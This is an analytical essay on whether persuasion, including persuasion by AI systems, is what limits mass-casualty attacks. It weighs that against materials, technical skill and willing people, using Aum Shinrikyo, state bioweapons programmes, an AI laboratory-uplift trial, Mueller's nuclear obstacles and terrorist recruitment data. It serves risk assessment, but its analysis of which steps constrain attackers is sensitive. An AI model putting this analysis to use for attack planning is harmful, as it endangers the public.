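# Is persuasion ever the binding constraint on the way to catastrophic harm?

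## What it means for one step to be the binding constraint

To kill thousands of people, an attacker usually has to obtain materials, know how to use them and put everything in place, and also needs other people to take part, stay silent or give access. Researchers disagree about which of these requirements decides whether a catastrophe happens. Some think the technical and material steps do, and that willing people are comparatively easy to find. Others think willing people, trust and coordination are often scarcer than weapons or know-how. A third position is that the scarcity of willing people matters less than it seems, because an attacker can buy cooperation, force it, or find a route that needs nobody's consent. The dispute now has practical consequences because AI systems can hold persuasive conversations with very many people, and the companies that build them have to decide whether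 to count that ability among the possible causes of mass death. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and five months later Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own list.

### The terms of the question

A pathway is a sequence of steps that must succeed for a given mass harm to happen. Safety engineers map such sequences with fault trees, which work back from a disaster to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and event trees, which follow the branches forward from a first event. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They break a scenario into measurable steps and treat risk as the product of three terms: how often somebody starts the sequence, the probability that it then succeeds, and the size of the resulting harm. The first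 term splits into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes in a year. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), counts the work among a small number of foundational publications in the field. The method is still new, and Murray and colleagues admit that there is little data on realised harm to check it against. Still, it shows that people enter a pathway in two places, through the number who start the sequence and at the steps where those people need somebody else.

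Severe harm here means harm on the scale that AI developers plan for, which varies even within one company. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets it far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The higher threshold may not last, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI is revising the 2025 document. The choice of threshold affects which step is the binding constraint. A lone attacker can kill fifty people without persuading anybody, whereas harming thousands would more often take a group, which first has to form. One exception is a single terrorist who starts an epidemic, a case that Righetti and Halstead, whose estimates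 Murray and colleagues discuss, have worked on.

Persuasion is any communication meant to change what someone believes or does. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from two other forms of influence, coercion and exploitation. In their scheme, a person can, at least in theory, resist persuasion. Coercion works through threats or other incentives that a person cannot resist, and exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. An attacker who bribes or threatens an accomplice has bypassed persuasion. Getting past a step by another route, such as payment, force, a software flaw or a machine, is called substitution.

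Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their capacity to reason. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, contrast it with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the listener's scrutiny. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their own distinction is hard to sustain. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise but also shames the client's body. A recruiter for an armed group can similarly mix the two by describing a real grievance accurately while lying about what the group intends. The mixture hardly matters for the attack, because a recruit won over by honest argument may be just as useful to the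 group as one it deceived.

Persuasion can be a harm in itself or one step in another harm. Akbulut and colleagues separate the harm that manipulation does by subverting a person's reasoning from the harm that follows if the person then acts against their own interest. Both fall on the person being manipulated. But if a stranger talks a guard into leaving a gate open, the people behind the gate may lose a great deal even if the guard loses nothing. The guard is a human gatekeeper, a person whose consent, help or inattention an attacker needs at some step, and the dispute over binding constraints is about cases like this one. Fraud, political manipulation and the slow loss of public trust raise the separate question of how much damage persuasion does without any further step. A single document can treat persuasion differently in these two roles. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category of its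 own but still counted social engineering (tricking people into granting access or help) among the things a model might need to manage to carry out a long attack without human direction.

The marginal contribution of an input is the change in the probability or size of a harm when that input increases and the others stay fixed. It depends on the baseline. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures additional harm against a baseline without generative AI, while OpenAI, for biological and chemical threats, compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Uplift is a narrower measure of how much more successful people with a tool are at a task than people without it. An experiment can measure uplift directly. Marginal contribution is harder to measure, because a tool may double people's success at one step but barely change the probability of harm if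 another step is the binding constraint.

A step is the binding constraint when it is the input whose shortage limits the outcome, so that more of it would change the outcome most. The term comes from growth economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) advised governments short of political capital to drop long lists of reforms and first relieve whatever held growth back most. In their model, every distortion in an economy has a multiplier, which is the welfare gain from easing it slightly, and the multiplier falls to zero once the constraint stops binding. How well the idea fits mass harm depends on how the inputs combine.

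### When every step must succeed

The simplest pathway is a chain in which one failure ends the attempt. Its probability is

P = p1 × p2 × ... × pn

where each p is the probability that a step succeeds once the steps before it have. Take four steps with purely illustrative values: materials 0.10, technique 0.05, people 0.20 and secrecy 0.50. Then P is 0.0005, or one success in 2,000 attempts.

Doubling any of the four probabilities doubles P, whether that step is the easiest or the hardest. The fact that nothing happens without people therefore doesn't show that they are the bottleneck, since the same is true of materials. The steps differ in how far their probabilities can still rise, because none can exceed 1.

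| Step | Illustrative probability | P if the step became certain | P multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 0.10 | 0.005 | 10 |
| Technique | 0.05 | 0.01 | 20 |
| People | 0.20 | 0.0025 | 5 |
| Secrecy | 0.50 | 0.001 | 2 |

Technique has the most room for improvement, four times as much as people, but a tool may achieve only a small part of it. Technique often rests on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and by working with others, not from written instructions. Suppose better instructions raise technique only from 0.05 to 0.06, while better persuasion raises the people step from 0.20 to 0.30. The instructions raise P by a fifth, to 0.0006. The persuasion raises it by half, to 0.00075, even though technique remains by far the less likely step to succeed. If the sizes of the two improvements were reversed, the ranking would reverse too. The effect of persuasion on the chain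 depends on the ratio of a step's probability after persuasion to its probability before, and nobody can infer that ratio from the step's difficulty.

The chain also describes a single attempt, and the number of attempts, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. If each attempt has a 0.0005 chance of success, 100 attempts a year would bring one success every twenty years on average, and 1,000 attempts a year would bring one every two years. On these figures, propaganda that raised the number of attempts tenfold would multiply the expected number of successes by 10, while a recruiter who never failed would multiply it by 5. That holds only if the newcomers are as competent as those who would have tried anyway, which is doubtful.

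The invented numbers can be compared with estimates for cyber attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of attacks from four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes, the probability of success and the damage per attack. No single factor played the key role in the increase in risk they attributed to AI. Nine security experts gave estimates for one of the models, and they disagreed much more about the quantities than about the probabilities. The models measure economic damage, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, so the work isn't evidence about what limits mass killing. It does suggest that the least certain part of an estimate of persuasion's effect would be the number of people it might prompt to act.

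Multiplying the steps' probabilities misleads when steps affect each other. If a group doubles its chance of finding enough people, to 0.40, but its chance of staying secret falls by half, to 0.25, because each new recruit could talk, P is still 0.0005. Recruiting can also improve another step, as when a new recruit is a specialist who improves the group's technique. For their cyber scenarios, Murray and colleagues use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of one event can depend on others. A pathway that relies on people trusting each other probably needs a similar method.

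Coarser models cannot show whether people are the scarce input. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues quote a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues with three factors: the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if someone does. An attacker's own willingness falls under the second factor, and accomplices and gatekeepers could fall under the second or the third, so no factor isolates the need for willing people.

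### When the scarcest input sets the total

Some inputs cannot make up for each other at all. Imagine a movement, again with illustrative numbers, that has materials for 40 teams, skill for 3 and recruits for 12. It can field

min(40, 3, 12) = 3

capable teams. Twelve more recruits change nothing, and neither does more material. Skill for a fourth team adds a fourth team, and so on up to twelve, at which point recruits become the shortage and further training stops helping. Only in this pattern is "binding" strict. One input has a positive marginal contribution and the others have none.

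People often use the word "bottleneck" more loosely. Murray and colleagues describe an analysis of AI-assisted cyber attacks in which Rodriguez and colleagues counted as a bottleneck any step that takes at least 10 per cent of the estimated resources for the attack. By that test, as many as ten steps could be bottlenecks at once, and an expensive step would qualify even if the attackers had money to spare. But a step can use a large share of the resources without being what limits the attack. Hausmann and colleagues give a parallel from economics: very high taxes on borrowing abroad may have almost no effect on growth if what the economy lacks is demand for investment. Similarly, recruiting may be a group's most laborious task even when it has more recruits than it can use.

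The example leaves out that skills belong to people. A movement short of skill can train its members, or it can persuade a specialist to join, in which case persuasion has relieved a shortage that looked purely technical. More ordinary recruits would still be useless, but one specialist may be worth a team. Showing that skill is scarce would therefore not be enough to show that persuasion makes no difference. One would also have to know whether skill is scarce because few specialists exist or because those who exist refuse to join.

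### When another route is open

Suppose that an attacker can get into a facility with the help of an insider, with an illustrative probability of 0.02, or by technical means, with a probability of 0.10. If the attacker tries both and the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.118

Doubling the insider route to 0.04 raises the overall probability of success only to 0.136, an increase of about 15 per cent, whereas in a chain the same change would have doubled it. Doubling the technical route instead gives 0.216. An attacker who can make only one attempt will presumably choose the better route, so improving the insider route makes no difference until its probability exceeds 0.10.

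Persuasion therefore matters little while a better route is open, but it matters again once that route closes. If the facility's owners completely repaired the technical weakness, the attacker's overall chance of success would fall to 0.02, and doubling the insider route's chance of success would then double the total. Whether persuasion is the binding constraint therefore depends partly on what defenders have done about the other routes.

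The effect of a small improvement in persuasion is a poor guide to the effect of a large one. If persuasion became so effective that the insider route worked half the time, and the technical route stayed at 0.10, the total probability of success would be 0.55. The substitution argument is therefore good against a modest improvement in persuasion but weak against an extreme one, and people who make it should say which they have in mind.

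### Scarce people and effective persuasion

Most pathways would mix these patterns, though not necessarily in the same way. In the same year, one plot may lack skill and another may lack people. In *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, Rodrik (2010) urged development economists to diagnose each case instead of advocating or opposing particular approaches. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) wrote a guide to identifying a country's constraint, *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*. Any general claim that persuasion is, or is not, the bottleneck in mass harm calls for the same caution, and needs an argument about which pathways are common and which are the most dangerous.

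Persuasion also has to be separated from the other ways a group can recruit. In the four-step chain, the group had a 0.20 probability of finding the people it needed. Suppose it could find them either by persuasion, with a probability of 0.05, or by payment and threats, with a probability of 0.16. Together these give 0.202, about the same as before. Doubling the group's chance of finding people by any means would still double the probability of the attack. Doubling the success of persuasion alone would raise the probability of finding people only to 0.244, and the probability of the attack by about a fifth. If the two figures were swapped, doubling the success of persuasion would raise the probability of the attack by three quarters. People are equally scarce in both cases, so the difference comes from how the group is likely to recruit them.

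Whether persuasion is the binding constraint depends on two questions that call for different evidence. The first is whether attacks fail or never begin for lack of willing people. The second is whether persuasion is what supplies those people, rather than money, fear, orders, old friendships or a conviction they already held. A record of plots that collapsed for lack of accomplices would help show whether willing people are scarce, but it could not show that a more persuasive recruiter would have found any. An experiment in which a chatbot changes people's minds would be evidence that persuasion works, but it would not show whether any attack had been held back for lack of the people a chatbot can persuade.

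## The case that materials, skill and logistics are the bottleneck

Some groups have had money, followers and the intent to kill on a large scale, but failed because they could not make their weapons work. People who think technique is the bottleneck rely most on the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, credits the group with impressive resources, dedicated personnel and high motivation. He infers from its failure to build a biological weapon capable of mass casualties that such weapons may be far harder to make than many people had claimed. In the four-step chain, the argument is that the people step was already close to 1 for Aum, so better recruiting would have added almost nothing.

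### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist and masseur, started Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership at about 4,000 by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan alone by 1995. The group made money from electronics businesses and restaurants and required members to sign over their estates, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*. The Mackenzie Institute, a Canadian think tank, cites a Japanese police estimate that the group had more than $1 billion in assets, and says its followers included scientists and students from top universities.

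The violence began after a follower drowned by accident during a ritual in 1988 and Asahara had the body burned to hide the death. Members then killed the dead man's best friend, who was trying to leave, and later a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and infant son. In 1990 the group spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Bleek thinks this defeat probably shifted Asahara's aim from surviving an apocalypse to starting one.

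Much of what outsiders know about Aum's weapons comes from Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the team, which interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the group, some of them in prison. One of the study's ten summary observations, reprinted in Wittes (2011), *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, is that even a retrospective account like this one has gaps and uncertainties.

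The biological programme produced very large quantities of liquid but caused no known human casualties. Members sprayed it from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, and nobody appears to have fallen ill. One member fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of disease. Bleek calls the failure overdetermined. The group probably never had a harmful culture. Even with one, it would probably have struggled to grow it, and even if it had succeeded, its crude methods would have harmed few people outside the group.

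The chemical programme, however, killed about twenty people and made thousands ill when the group released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Matsumoto attack targeted the judges in a legal dispute involving the group. They survived, but the wind shifted and people in a nearby apartment building died. The group is the only non-state group known to have developed its own advanced chemical weapons, and its attacks killed far fewer people than the thousands in OpenAI's 2025 framework, although that threshold also counts grave injuries.

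Danzig explained the difference between the two programmes by the kind of skill each needs. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports him saying that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel. The group's chief biologist had studied viruses and lacked practice in the work he was supposed to do. Fox News's *Study* quotes the team's rule of thumb that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years.

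### Whether Aum lacked skill or trust

The same record can also be read as showing that Aum lacked skill partly because its leaders trusted so few people with the work. Aum had thousands of members, but roughly a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks, and the leadership did most of the key work on the weapons. Other members staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were making. In the summary that Wittes reprinted, Danzig and colleagues say that keeping the work among the leaders made it easier to hide but significantly limited the skills they could draw on. A group that dared to confide in more of its members, or to approach outsiders, would have had a better chance of finding someone who knew how to grow bacteria.

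A group can be short of trust and still be able to persuade, though. Asahara had persuaded thousands of people to hand over their property. His top members readily won other leaders over to violence, and they persuaded, isolated or killed those who disagreed. Danzig and colleagues found no evident resistance to the move from conventional weapons to biological and chemical ones. At least one member did balk, leaving the toxin out of devices meant for a station shortly before the subway attack. His refusal probably saved no lives, because none of the group's biological agents is known to have hurt anybody.

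The leaders lacked confidence that people outside the circle would keep quiet. Being more persuasive would have helped only if it had made those people reliably silent, and each new confidant would still have been one more person who could talk. The group did look abroad for specialists, and the National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024) lists the group's repeated, unsuccessful attempts to hire Russian nuclear scientists. A better recruiter might have helped there, but a willing physicist would not have given the group the uranium it also failed to obtain.

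Some of Aum's troubles came from its leadership rather than from problems of skill or trust. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara, and the hierarchy gave control of the programmes to people who judged them badly. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* blames unchecked fantasy, self-imposed ideological limits and capricious leadership. More devotion would probably have made this worse, because devoted followers are unlikely to tell their leader that his favourite project has failed. Bleek concludes that the group's own bungling explains its biological failures about as well as the inherent difficulty of the work does, and he thinks later groups may be less inept. Aum is therefore good evidence that money, followers and intent are not enough, but weaker evidence about how a competent group would fare.

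### Tacit knowledge in state programmes

States have had fewer of these problems. They can employ hundreds of trained scientists, fund them for decades and order them to work together. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that state programmes were nevertheless slow and expensive and rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent. Her evidence comes from archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In her account, the greatest barrier is the need for tacit knowledge, because living organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to how people handle them. A programme therefore advances only as fast as its people can develop this knowledge and pass it on.

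Scientists learn from one another when they can talk freely, see each other's failures and stay together for years. To avoid detection, a covert programme splits them into separate groups and restricts what they may tell each other. This secrecy slows the learning needed to build the weapon, even when everyone involved is willing.

This is stronger support for the technical view than Aum is, because an eccentric leader and a dozen followers can't explain the disappointments of a superpower's programme. It also weakens the earlier point that one specialist persuaded to join may be worth a whole team. If much of the knowledge is held by people who have worked together, a single recruit brings only part of it, and recruiting can't replace the time needed to develop the rest. Trust still matters, since leaders who trusted their staff would need to compartmentalise the work less, but persuading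 people to join is a small part of building that kind of organisation.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

If tacit knowledge is the obstacle, it matters whether an AI model can teach it. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial of this, in which they gave 153 novices a set of tasks in a physical laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. The primary endpoint was completion of the whole set, which 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the others achieved. If the groups were nearly equal in size, that is four people against five.

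An estimate of uplift across the individual tasks was more favorable to the models. People with AI help were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI having reduced the success rate by about a quarter or having more than doubled it.

That uncertainty grows much larger over a sequence of tasks. If the true gain were 1.4 times on each of five successive tasks, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold, provided no task's success rate was already too high to rise that much. If the true effect were at the bottom of the interval, the chance would fall by more than three quarters. The trial found no gain in completed sets, but with so few completions in either group, it would more likely than not have missed even a doubling.

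The result fits the view that instructions alone, however good, do not turn a novice into a laboratory worker. But the study tested models from mid-2025, and later models may be better at explaining, watching and correcting, so it cannot set a limit on what they add. It also did not test people who already had scientific training, as Aum's leaders did, or cover large-scale production and dispersal, where Aum also struggled. Repeating the study with current models would bear directly on the argument of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that people with a motive for mass killing have mostly lacked the ability.

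### Mueller's twenty obstacles

The political scientist John Mueller applies the technical argument to a whole pathway. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (2010), an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, he takes what most experts consider the likeliest route to nuclear terrorism, in which a group acquires stolen material, builds a crude bomb itself and smuggles it to the target. He counts 20 obstacles that the group would have to overcome in sequence. If its chance at each is 50 per cent, its chance of overcoming all of them is

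0.5^20 = 1 in 1,048,576

or slightly less than one in a million. Mueller says that this figure deliberately favours the terrorists. At one chance in three per obstacle, which he finds somewhat more realistic, the result is about one in 3.5 billion.

His account of the route contains about fifteen requirements, fewer than his twenty obstacles because some are broad. The table below sorts the requirements by what each mainly depends on. This took some judgement, because several would fit under two headings.

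| Mainly depends on | Requirements in Mueller's account | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Enough genuine fissile material; an equipped workshop; money for a long operation | 3 |
| Technique | A precise design adapted to the purpose; exacting manufacture; competent handling of the finished weapon | 3 |
| Logistics | Moving the material while under pursuit; crossing borders; hiding the workshop for months; getting the weapon into the target country | 4 |
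| People | Insiders who will take the material; paid confederates who neither cheat nor inform; specialists who join and stay loyal; friends and relatives who suspect nothing; dedicated helpers in the target country | 5 |

The largest group of requirements concerns people, which is surprising because others often cite this argument to show how technically difficult nuclear terrorism is. Two of the logistical requirements also depend on people, since border staff must fail to act on any suspicion and neighbours must not wonder about the strangers at the workshop. Counting these two, seven of the fifteen requirements depend on what other people do.

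Mueller's most vivid passages are often about loyalty. An insider has reason to fear that the terrorists will kill him after the theft to cover their trail. Criminals capable enough to be useful can also see the opportunity for extortion, and governments would probably offer huge rewards to informants. These passages support the claim that trust is scarce at least as well as they support the claim that bombs are hard to build. They give less support to the idea that persuasion would create that trust, because most of the people in them are weighing money and danger.

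As with the four-step chain, the arithmetic cannot settle which kind of obstacle matters more. Suppose that six of the twenty depend on people, and that a very persuasive organiser raises the chance at each of those six from 0.5 to 0.9. The total rises by a factor of

(0.9 ÷ 0.5)^6 ≈ 34

to about one in 31,000. Raising six technical obstacles from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the total by exactly the same 34. Because Mueller gives every obstacle the same probability, his figures contain no information about which one is hardest or could improve most.

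### How far the multiplication holds

The result depends heavily on its inputs. If a group had a 0.9 chance at each of the twenty obstacles, it would succeed about 12 times in 100. An analyst who described the same route as ten obstacles, and kept the 50 per cent chance at each, would get one in 1,024. Nobody has measured the individual chances, and the analyst chooses how many steps to divide a plot into.

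The obstacles are also not independent, because a group with skill, money and discipline is likely to do well at most of them and a careless group is likely to do badly. Suppose one group in a hundred has a 0.9 chance at every step and all the others have 0.5. The average chance at the first step is then barely above a half, but the average chance of completing all twenty is about one in 820, more than a thousand times Mueller's first figure. Nearly four in five of the groups that got past the tenth step would be capable ones, so the average chance at each later step would be much better than 50 per cent. Whether such groups exist matters most, and that is hard to infer from averages across ordinary terrorists.

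Groups can also try again. On Mueller's first figure, repeating the entire plot a hundred times would still leave the odds at about one in 10,000. Retrying individual steps helps far more. With two independent attempts at each step, a 0.5 chance becomes 0.75, and the chance of completing all twenty rises to about one in 315. With three attempts, it is about one in 14. A real plot would not get that many chances at every step, because an insider who reports an approach to the police may end the plot. Retries therefore help most with technical work that a group can do in private, and least with steps that depend on a stranger keeping quiet.

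Aum returned to its weapons after repeated failures and accidents. Danzig compared such groups to players of Russian roulette who pull the trigger on one empty chamber after another until they reach a loaded one. Police were remarkably lax, but even an occasional arrest could set the weapons programmes back. When police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the group expected an imminent raid and dismantled its facilities, which the police did not know about. Fear of discovery kept reducing the time Aum had to work, which was one of its most useful resources.

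Another criticism is that there are other routes to the same weapon. Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security at Harvard, and Michael Levi, in *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), both consider several kinds of plot instead of a single typical one. But having four routes as hard as Mueller's would only about quadruple a very small probability. The criticism is stronger if one of the other routes is much easier, for instance because a state hands over a finished bomb or someone steals one.

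In a later chapter, the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Alarmism*, Mueller doubts that terrorists could get a finished bomb from a friendly state or steal one. A government that gave a bomb away would risk discovery, and the terrorists might explode it somewhere the donor did not want, even on the donor's own soil. He quotes Bunn, who thinks a ruler bent on keeping power is highly unlikely to give such a weapon to people he cannot control. Mueller adds that "almost no one would trust al Qaeda". Thieves would have to overcome locks, separately stored parts and devices that destroy the weapon if someone tampers with it. Lack of trust thus seems to be the main obstacle to getting a bomb from a friendly state, while the obstacles to theft seem at least partly technical.

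### Why so few groups try

All these calculations assume that a group has already decided to make the attempt, and very few have. In *Assessing the Risk of Islamist Terrorists Using Human Vectors* (Bale, Hynes and Reidy, 2019), Jeffrey Bale argues that the literature has concentrated on materials and capabilities even though the threat is first of all a "demand-side" problem. He reasons that if extremist groups had no interest in such weapons, it would not matter whether they could get them. That is true, but it shows only that motive is necessary. The ability to make the weapons is necessary too.

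Forest (2012), in *Framework for Analyzing the Future Threat of WMD Terrorism*, notes that private firms dealing in WMD-related materials and technologies have multiplied over recent decades, yet WMD attacks and plots have not risen meaningfully. He infers that something besides practical difficulty must be holding groups back, and suggests that many expect few strategic benefits and fear losing their supporters. This is evidence against materials as the binding constraint, but weaker evidence against skill, because more material doesn't help a group that lacks skilled people. Forest himself reports that most terrorist groups have had great trouble attracting competent scientists and engineers.

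Technical difficulty may also be part of why groups lose interest. Forest describes terrorists as somewhat averse to risk and thinks fear of failure steers them away from complicated weapons. Mueller quotes a memo from an al Qaeda laptop that advised using what was available and not despairing over what was out of reach. He also cites a study of al Qaeda's records that found only $2,000 to $4,000 set aside for research on weapons of mass destruction. The National Academies take al Qaeda's interest more seriously and point to its efforts to steal nuclear material and recruit scientists, though they know of no terrorist group that acquired a nuclear or radiological device in the fifteen years before their 2024 report. If Mueller and Forest are right that difficulty discourages people before they start, technical help that made such weapons look achievable would increase both the number of attempts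 and the chance that each succeeds.

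## The case that willing people, trust and coordination are the scarce input

Some ways of killing strangers don't require a workshop, a scientist or smuggled material. Almost anybody could have used them for a long time, but very few people do. Those who think willing people are the bottleneck start from this gap. Millions of people already have the materials and skill for a simple attack, so the number of such attacks depends on how many people are willing to act.

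### One attacker in 2,400

After the attack on London Bridge in June 2017, the terrorism researcher Brian Michael Jenkins asked why such attacks did not happen almost daily. In RAND's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?* (2017), he started from surveys in which 5 per cent of America's estimated 3.3 million Muslims had a favourable view of violent jihadists. He worked this out as roughly 60,000 adult men. Recent attackers, most of them acting alone, had killed about five people per attack, so if every man in the pool had acted, the toll would have been

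60,000 × 5 = 300,000

One per cent of the pool, or 600 men, would have killed about 3,000 people, slightly more than died on 11 September 2001. Jenkins counts 25 homegrown jihadists who carried out attacks in the United States in the nearly 16 years after that date, and they killed fewer than 100 people in all. That is one man in 2,400, or about 0.04 per cent of the pool. (Jenkins himself gives a percentage a hundred times smaller, apparently because he read the fraction 0.0004 as a percentage.)

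The pool estimate is the weak part of this calculation. Its 5 per cent matches the share of Muslim Americans who held "even somewhat favorable" opinions of al-Qaeda in a 2011 Pew Research Center survey. Pew interviewed 1,033 people, according to the Star Tribune, so the 60,000 figure rests on about 50 respondents. Sampling error alone could put the pool between about 44,000 and 76,000.

Mild approval of terrorism in a poll is also poor evidence that someone might kill. The sociologist Charles Kurzman, in *Why Is It So Hard to Find a Suicide Bomber These Days?* (2011), cites a 2006 survey in which 24 per cent of Americans considered attacks on civilians justified, and nobody treats that as a count of potential attackers. If Jenkins had used only the 1 per cent who thought terrorist tactics were often justified, his pool would have been 12,000 and the rate one in 480. The rate depends heavily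 on the choice of pool, but almost everyone in each of these pools did nothing.

Jenkins's main explanation is that supporting violence differs from being willing to commit it. Mother Jones' *Suicide Is the Gating Item That Prevents Most Cases of Small-Scale Terror* (2016) adds that an effective attacker needs an unusual mix of enough self-discipline to train and enough recklessness to face almost certain death. On this account, a recruiter needs people with both traits, and anger alone doesn't give people either one.

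In Jenkins's example, people are strictly the binding constraint, because more vehicles or better instructions would have changed nothing. But if each attack kills five people, thousands of deaths would require hundreds of people to act, so the example is weaker evidence about a single catastrophic attack. Kurzman himself thinks the difficulty of using weapons of mass destruction probably explains why no Islamist group had carried out a devastating attack with them.

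### Al-Qaeda's shortage of recruits

Islamist militants told Muslims for decades that armed struggle was a personal duty for each of them. Yet Kurzman calculates that fewer than one Muslim in 15,000 joined the global movement over a quarter of a century, and fewer than one in 100,000 after September 2001. Al-Qaeda's leaders complained about how few joined. Osama bin Laden compared Muslims who stayed at home to sheep hoping that the wolves would stop killing them, and viewers of a 2008 recruitment video were repeatedly asked when they would become angry.

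The rate varies by movement. Kurzman reports that the military wing of Hamas, which fights for a particular territory, had grown to about one in 100 residents of Gaza. That is at least 150 times al-Qaeda's rate over the quarter-century, which suggests that willingness depends a great deal on what people are asked to fight for and where.

Al-Qaeda's largest attack may also have been smaller than planned for lack of people. A senior White House official said the original plan for September 2001 included strikes on the West Coast, which the group dropped because it could not find enough qualified attackers. Other officials testified that 19 hijackers took part because the organiser, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, could find and send no more. Their testimony is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it came after the CIA had interrogated him using methods that the American government had long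 denounced as torture.

Before his capture, Mohammed told a journalist that the group was never short of volunteers and that the problem was finding suitable ones who knew the West. Kurzman treats the claim about plentiful volunteers as bravado, since Mohammed spoke of only "scores" of them. The difficulty of finding suitable ones fits the officials' account. It also makes the shortage harder to classify, because doubling the number of volunteers in Karachi would not necessarily have produced one more man who could live unnoticed in Florida. Al-Qaeda lacked willing people with a particular background, just as Aum Shinrikyo lacked devoted people who were good at growing bacteria.

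### Whether attackers want mass death

A rival explanation is that most violent groups have never tried very hard to kill large numbers of people. Jenkins, then a RAND analyst, concluded in 1975 that terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead" (quoted in Miller, *Catastrophe Update*). In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976), he argued that mass casualties did not serve terrorists' goals and could alienate the population. Miller adds that Bruce Hoffman, who had also worked at RAND, challenged this view almost twenty years later.

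In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, the essayist Gwern Branwen infers from terrorist groups' behaviour that killing is not what matters most to them. Branwen reports that only about 35 per cent of the attacks in a large database injured anybody, and that groups keep choosing elaborate operations when simpler ones would kill more people. Groups recommend the simpler kind in their own propaganda, so ignorance is not a good explanation. Branwen accepts that stupidity or fanaticism might lead one group to sabotage itself, but doubts that either could explain the behaviour of nearly all groups over such a long period.

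Branwen's *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* argues that terrorists are motivated by company. It draws on the political scientist Max Abrahms, who found that none of 28 well-known terrorist campaigns achieved its stated policy goals by attacking civilians. Abrahms also noted that groups switch political platforms, fight rivals who share their aims and refuse to disband after their grievances have been resolved. This behaviour makes little sense as a political strategy, but more sense if members stay for friendship and standing. However, poor results are weak evidence about motives. People who badly want something often pursue it incompetently, and a group hunted by the police may choose a poor plan because it can keep that plan secret.

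Failed recruitment and low demand for mass killing would both result in few attacks, but they have different implications for persuasion. If an organiser wants to kill thousands but cannot find helpers, a more persuasive recruiter might find some. If a group's members mainly want comradeship, the same recruiter would bring in more people who want comradeship, and someone would still have to persuade the group to want a massacre. Bin Laden's complaints suggest that al-Qaeda suffered from failed recruitment. The nationalist and left-wing groups Jenkins studied in the 1970s are better examples of low demand.

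### The anthrax letters

People who already have rare skills are a separate test, because they have largely solved the technical steps. In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to American senators and news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) named Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army research institute, as the sole culprit. He had killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment.

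Investigators made preliminary checks on 1,040 people and looked at more than 400 of them in depth. Up to 377 people had been able to enter the relevant laboratories in two of the institute's buildings since 1997. The argument from these figures is that hundreds of people could have sent the letters and only one did, so the others lacked the will.

Having access doesn't mean having the skill, though. The department said very few researchers could do the work, and one specialist could name only about twelve, a list the department considered incomplete. That list can't give a meaningful rate of attackers among capable people, because investigators assembled it after an attack and it covers one moment in one country. One in about a dozen would be alarming, far above one in 2,400, but a fair count would include every capable scientist in all the years without an attack, and nobody has made such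 a count.

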